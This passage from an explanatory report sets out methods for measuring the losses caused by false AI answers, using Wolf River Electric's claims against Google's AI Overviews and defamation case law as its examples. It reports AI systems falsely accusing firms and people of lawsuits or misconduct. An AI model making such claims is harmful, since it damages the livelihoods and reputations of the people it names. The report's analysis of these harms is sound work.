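| 3 March | Signed contract | $39,680 | Lawsuits that appeared when the customer "Googled" the company |
| 4 March | Proposal | $26,400 | Online research that mentioned a lawsuit by the attorney general |
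| 5 March | Signed contract | $150,000 | Accusations on Google |
| 11 March | Solar and lighting projects for a non-profit | $174,044 | "Several lawsuits in the last year" with the attorney general's office |
| Total | | $390,124 | |

The Star gives the value of the terminated contracts as $388,000, slightly less than this total. Without the proposal, which the customer never signed, the total is $363,724.

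The $150,000 contract is the strongest evidence, because the customer blamed Google and left even after the chief executive explained that the accusation was false. The non-profit does not mention Google, and could have got the idea of a lawsuit from a competitor or a post on Reddit. A fifth customer sent a salesperson a screenshot of the false answer, which is excellent proof that the customer saw it, but the company doesn't say whether that customer cancelled.

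The much larger figures are based on inference. In a letter to Google in March 2025, the company put its damages for 2024 at $24.7 million, which The Star describes as lost sales. In June 2025 it estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The complaint identifies no customer lost in 2024, and the first Google Overview it quotes comes from a screenshot taken on 5 March 2025. Judge Bryan considered the $24.7 million only to decide when Google should have known that the dispute was worth more than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. He did not decide whether the company had lost $24.7 million.

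The company lost about $43,000 a day from the four customers over nine days. At that rate, it would have lost roughly $5.2 million between 2 September 2024 and the end of the year. For the loss to reach $24.7 million, the company must have lost almost four dollars in untraced sales for every dollar it could trace. That is possible, because most customers leave without giving a reason and the false claim may have appeared before September. But the nine days may have been unusually bad, since they ended just as the company sued.

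### Asking customers why they left

Tracing needs customers who are willing to talk and a record of what they were going to buy. It misses everyone who chose another firm without calling. It can also overstate the loss, because some customers would have cancelled anyway. Someone who regrets agreeing to a $40,000 purchase can use a lawsuit as an excuse to cancel.

A firm can get better evidence by asking every departing customer the same open question, such as "What made you decide?", before anyone mentions Google. Staff should write down the customer's exact words and then ask which page they saw. The evaluator can then adjust for ordinary cancellations. If 10% of signed contracts normally fall through, the expected loss from the $150,000 contract is $135,000 in sales.

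### Comparing a firm with its past and with other firms

Suppose a firm signs 100 contracts per month before a false claim appears and 70 per month afterwards. A *before-and-after comparison* attributes the entire monthly loss of 30 contracts to the claim. It requires only the firm's own sales records and the date the claim first appeared.

Anything else that changed at the same time will distort the result. The Minnesota attorney general really was suing solar lenders in 2024, and news of this may have made people wary of solar companies in general. The start date is often uncertain too. Wolf River knows when its employees noticed the false claim, but not when Google first showed it to a customer.

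*Difference-in-differences* compares the firm with similar firms that the system did not misdescribe, to remove changes that affect the whole trade. The figures below are invented.

| Contracts per month | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdescribed firm | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Similar firms, on average | 100 | 85 | 15 |
| Fall attributable to the false claim | | | 15 |

The calculation is (100 − 70) − (100 − 85) = 15, so the false claim accounts for half of the 30 lost contracts. This assumes that, without the claim, the firm's contracts would have fallen by as much as the other firms' did. The evaluator can check whether the firm's contracts and the others' rose and fell together in earlier months. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but still not proven.

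Contract counts also vary by chance. If customers decide independently, a count of around 100 contracts typically varies by about 10 from month to month. With one month of data before the claim and one after, the estimated loss is 15 contracts with a 95% margin of about ±26, which is too wide to show whether there was any loss. A year of data on each side reduces the margin to about ±7. Neither margin includes uncertainty about the comparison firms.

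Rivals make bad comparison firms if they gain the lost customers. Suppose the similar firms are five equal competitors who share all of them. The misdescribed firm's true loss is then 12.5 contracts a month, not 15. Each competitor gained 2.5 contracts and would otherwise have fallen to 82.5, and so would the misdescribed firm. If a single competitor picked up all the customers, the true loss would be only 7.5 contracts, half the estimate. In general, with *k* equal rivals who take every lost customer:

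**true loss = estimated loss × *k* / (*k* + 1)**

Wolf River's chief executive, Vladimir Marchenko, told The New York Times that some competitors mention the false lawsuit to potential clients to win their business.

Firms in another region avoid this problem, but they may face different subsidies, electricity prices and weather. Wolf River works in Minnesota, Wisconsin and Iowa, so an evaluator might look for comparison firms in Michigan. Using nearby firms can also make the estimate too low, because they lose sales too if the false claim makes local customers give up on solar panels altogether.

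### Combining several firms into one comparison

When no single firm is similar enough, an evaluator can use *synthetic control*. This method gives each comparison firm a weight, so that their weighted average matches the misdescribed firm as closely as possible before the claim appeared. The weights cannot be negative, and they add up to 1. The evaluator then applies the same weights to the comparison firms' later sales to predict what the misdescribed firm would have sold without the claim.

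| Comparison firm | Weight | Contracts before | Contracts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 110 | 90 |
| B | 0.3 | 90 | 80 |
| C | 0.1 | 70 | 70 |
| Weighted average | | 100 | 85 |

The misdescribed firm signed 70 contracts instead of the predicted 85, so the estimated loss is again 15 a month. In practice the evaluator would match many earlier months rather than one average, because three weights can easily match a single number by chance.

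To check whether a gap of 15 is unusual, the evaluator repeats the calculation for each comparison firm, as though the system had misdescribed that firm instead. If there are 19 comparison firms and none has a gap that large, the chance of this happening if the misdescription had no effect is about 1 in 20.

Synthetic control needs several years of monthly sales from many firms, and competitors have little reason to share theirs. Building permits may substitute for sales data where they are public and name the contractor. The method also works poorly for the largest firm in a market, because an average of smaller firms is always lower than its sales. For Wolf River, an evaluator would have to compare growth rates or include large firms from other states. A plumber with three jobs a month has too few sales for any of these comparisons.

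### Multiplying the steps together

The expected loss formula works even for a firm with very few sales, because it doesn't need a visible fall in them. Suppose that people ask 2,000 questions about a firm in a year, 25% of the answers contain a false claim, and readers see and believe it in 40% of those cases. Believing it reduces the chance of a contract by 10 percentage points, and the average contract is worth $30,000 in sales:

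**2,000 × 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.1 × $30,000 = $600,000**

The system gives 500 false answers, readers believe 200 of them, and the firm loses 20 contracts.

The weakness is that errors in the factors multiply. If the true value of each of the first four factors is half the estimate, the result falls by a factor of 16, to $37,500. If each true value is double the estimate, the result rises to $9.6 million. All four are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction unless the errors share a cause. If the errors are independent, and each factor's 95% range runs from half to double its estimate, the range for the result is roughly $150,000 to $2.4 million. That is still too wide to settle a dispute, but an evaluator can use it to judge whether a claim of $25 million is plausible.

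The evaluator can also compare the formula's result with sales data. The difference-in-differences example gave 15 lost contracts a month, or 180 a year, which is nine times the formula's 20. If both results concerned the same firm, the gap might mean that the false claim spread beyond the people who asked the AI, or that the comparison firms were a poor match. The evaluator should find out which before reporting either number, and should not average the two.

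### Lost revenue and lost profit

The $600,000 is lost revenue, whereas *V* in the expected loss formula leaves out what the firm would have spent to do the work. An invented $30,000 contract might break down like this:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contract price | $30,000 |
| Panels, installers' wages and sales commission, which the firm avoids | $21,000 |
| **Loss to the firm (*V*)** | **$9,000** |
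| Share of rent and office salaries, which the firm pays anyway | $6,600 |
| Profit in the firm's accounts | $2,400 |

Twenty lost contracts cost this firm $180,000, not $600,000. Multiplying the twenty contracts by the $2,400 profit on each would give only $48,000, which is too low because the firm still has to pay its rent.

If Wolf River also avoided costs equal to 70% of the price of each lost contract, it would have lost about $7.4 million on $24.7 million in lost sales, and about $117,000 on the four traced customers. The real percentage could be quite different. The company loses more if a customer cancels after it has bought the panels, and less if it has a waiting list and can bring another job forward. An evaluator needs the company's accounts and order book to work out the percentage.

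### What research on online ratings suggests

Research on customer ratings can help an evaluator judge whether an estimated loss is realistic. In the best-known study, *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011), the economist Michael Luca compared Seattle restaurants' Yelp ratings with their revenue from 2003 to 2009. Yelp rounds ratings to the nearest half star, so a restaurant averaging 3.24 shows three stars and one averaging 3.26 shows three and a half, although their customers liked them almost equally. Luca compared restaurants on either side of these thresholds, and the same restaurants over time, and estimated that one extra star raises revenue by 5% to 9%.

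The rounding resembles a misdescription because it changes the information about a restaurant but not the restaurant itself. Luca found an effect only for independent restaurants, probably because diners already know what to expect from chains. In *Learning from the Crowd* (2012), a study of restaurant reservations in San Francisco, Anderson and Magruder found that an extra half star made restaurants sell out more often, and that the effect was larger when diners had less information from other sources. Both findings suggest that a false answer will do more damage to a little-known firm than to a famous one.

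The 5% to 9% figure doesn't transfer well. Everyone who looks at a restaurant on Yelp sees its rating, while only some of a firm's customers receive the false answer, which would make the loss smaller. But a fraud accusation is much more serious than a missing star, and someone buying solar panels has more to lose than someone choosing where to have dinner, which would make the loss larger. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

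The range is still useful as a check. In the difference-in-differences example, the firm lost 15 of the 85 contracts it would otherwise have signed, or 18%. That is at least twice the effect of one star, so the evaluator should ask whether enough customers could have seen the false claim. A loss of $24.7 million would be 9% of sales only for a company that would otherwise have sold about $274 million a year. If Wolf River is much smaller, its claim implies a far larger effect than Luca found.

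### What the reader would have seen instead

An estimate also depends on what the evaluator assumes would have replaced the false answer. In the earlier roofing experiment, 30% of participants chose the firm after a false AI answer. The table adds an invented figure for ordinary search results.

| Alternative to the false answer | Choose the firm | Loss caused by the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct AI answer | 50% | 20 points |
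| No information about the firm | 48% | 18 points |
| Ordinary search results | 42% | 12 points |

Ordinary search results can be worse for a firm than a correct AI answer because they include genuine complaints. When someone at Wolf River searched for "wolf river electric lawsuit" on 12 March 2025, the results below the Overview included a Yelp rating of 2.2 out of 5 from ten reviews, a page of complaints at the Better Business Bureau, and a 4.0 rating from 41 reviews. A customer might have hesitated even without the Overview, but none of these reviews amounted to a lawsuit by the attorney general.

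The right baseline depends on the question. To estimate how much a firm lost because a false statement was published, ordinary search results are usually the best baseline, because readers would have seen them if Google had shown no Overview. A provider deciding whether to correct an answer or remove it should compare both options with the false answer. For the roofing firm, a correction recovers 20 points, while removal recovers 12 if the reader then turns to ordinary results.

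A claimant will prefer the baseline that gives 20 points, and a provider will prefer the one that gives 12. Evaluators should therefore choose the baseline before they see the results, and also report the results under the other baselines.

### Loss to the firm and loss to society

When a customer switches from one roofer to another, most of the first roofer's loss is the second roofer's gain. Suppose a roofer loses 20 jobs because of a false claim, each worth $9,000 after avoided costs. Sixteen of the homeowners hire a competitor, and each gets a job worth $1,000 less to them for the same price. The other four skip the repair, which would have been worth $2,000 more to each of them than its price.

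| Who gains or loses | Amount |
|---|---|
| Misdescribed firm | −$180,000 |
| Competitors | +$144,000 |
| Homeowners who hired a competitor | −$16,000 |
| Homeowners who gave up | −$8,000 |
| Society as a whole | −$60,000 |

The loss to society is a third of the loss to the firm. The smaller figure matters for decisions such as how much a country should spend on preventing these errors. It does not reduce the compensation the firm deserves, since the firm did nothing to justify losing $144,000 to its competitors.

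The calculation also leaves out slower effects. Firms may spend money checking AI answers about them. If honest work no longer protects a firm's reputation, firms have less reason to do it. Not every loss to a firm is a harm. A true warning about a fraudulent roofer drives away that roofer's customers but benefits everyone else.

### The cost of silence

Providers could avoid many false statements by naming fewer firms. Manic (2026) argues in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* that legal liability will make AI systems cautious, and that they will stop naming businesses whose identity is ambiguous. The Munich judgment prompted this argument, and Foo (2026), in *Google to challenge German ruling*, expected the case to have effects beyond the dispute itself.

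As a group, firms can lose more when an AI system stops naming them than when it makes false claims about some of them. Suppose a system names each of 1,000 small firms to 500 potential customers a year, and each mention raises the chance of a job by one percentage point. Each firm gains five jobs on average. At $9,000 per job, that is $45,000 per firm and $45 million in total. If false claims cost 50 of those firms $180,000 each, the damage is $9 million. A provider that stopped naming all 1,000 firms would prevent that damage, but the firms would lose five times as much in work. Most of the lost jobs would probably go to larger firms that the system still named.

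These numbers are invented, and Manic offers an argument rather than a measurement. An evaluator could test the argument by searching for local businesses from within Germany and Austria, before and after a German ruling, and comparing how often the answers name small firms. The comparison would fail if Google changed its answers in both countries at once. Providers also have a less drastic option than silence, which is to keep naming a firm but leave out any accusation that the cited pages don't make about it. This would have removed the false claim of a lawsuit from the Overviews about Wolf River.

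### Individuals and losses without a price

Most of these methods fail for a person who applies for one job, because there are no monthly sales to compare and employers seldom explain a rejection. An evaluator can only estimate how much the AI answer changed the person's chance of being hired. Suppose a false criminal record in an answer reduces an applicant's chance of a job from 20% to 5%, and the job would have paid $10,000 a year more than the next best option for three years. The expected loss is 0.15 × $30,000 = $4,500. This is an average across applicants. Out of 100 such applicants, about 15 lose $30,000 each and the other 85 lose no income.

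Some losses have no market price, such as MacIsaac's fear of going on stage. The Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning had a similar experience, though with an AI-written article rather than an AI answer. According to The Star, a news site used a chatbot to write about a broadcaster on trial for alleged sexual misconduct and put Fanning's photograph at the top. Microsoft's MSN portal then showed the article to readers in Ireland. Fanning, who faced no such charge, called what Microsoft did "traumatising".

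Researchers can ask people how much they would pay to avoid such an experience, but the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded and how much money people have. It is better to report these harms separately, with the number of people affected, what they were accused of and how long the accusation lasted. If an evaluator leaves these harms out because they have no price, the total will make it look as if only false answers about businesses do harm.

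### Proven and presumed damages

Courts can award *proven damages* for losses that a claimant can document, such as a cancelled contract, and *presumed damages* for harm to reputation that the claimant can't measure. Courts assume this harm occurred because people rarely explain why they avoided a person or company. US states traditionally allow presumed damages for *defamation per se*, which means statements so damaging by nature that the claimant doesn't have to prove a loss. Accusing a company of dishonest business practices is a standard example.

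In its letter to Google, Wolf River claimed both the $24.7 million and presumed damages "without requiring proof of specific financial harm". By contrast, Keene's amended complaint against Google contains only a claim for defamation per se, according to Bot Mutiny.

The 1985 US Supreme Court case *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* shows how few readers a claimant may need. A credit agency told five subscribers that a construction contractor had filed for bankruptcy. The agency had mistaken a former employee's bankruptcy filing for the contractor's own. A jury awarded $50,000 in compensatory or presumed damages and $300,000 in punitive damages, and the Supreme Court let the award stand.

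When a statement concerns a matter of public interest, a claimant seeking presumed damages must prove, as Keene has to, that the defendant knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Minnesota's Supreme Court applied this rule to private claimants in *Maethner v. Someplace Safe* (2019). A supposed fraud lawsuit by the attorney general could well count as a matter of public interest. If it does, Wolf River may be able to recover its proven losses by showing that Google was negligent, but would have to meet the higher standard to recover presumed damages. English law is stricter about loss, and lets a business sue for defamation only if the statement has caused it serious financial loss or is likely to.

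This is why the four traced customers matter so much, even though they account for less than 2% of the sales that the company says it lost in 2024. Futurism's *Pants on Fire* reports that the law professor Eugene Volokh told Politico the company has evidence that many libelled people struggle to produce. If a jury accepts that evidence, its award may well survive an appeal. In an article on defamation cases that did not involve AI, the law firm Benesch concludes that appeal courts seldom change an award when the trial record supports the extent of the harm.

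However, evaluators should not treat awards as measurements of loss, because an award may include presumed harm and punishment, and it depends on what the claimant could prove. Settlements reveal even less. In August 2025, Meta settled a lawsuit by Starbuck over its own chatbot's false statements and hired him as an adviser, but did not disclose whether it paid him. Nina Brown, a professor of media law at Syracuse University, expects AI companies to settle the cases they might lose. Those cases are also the most likely to contain good evidence of lost sales, which a settlement can keep private.
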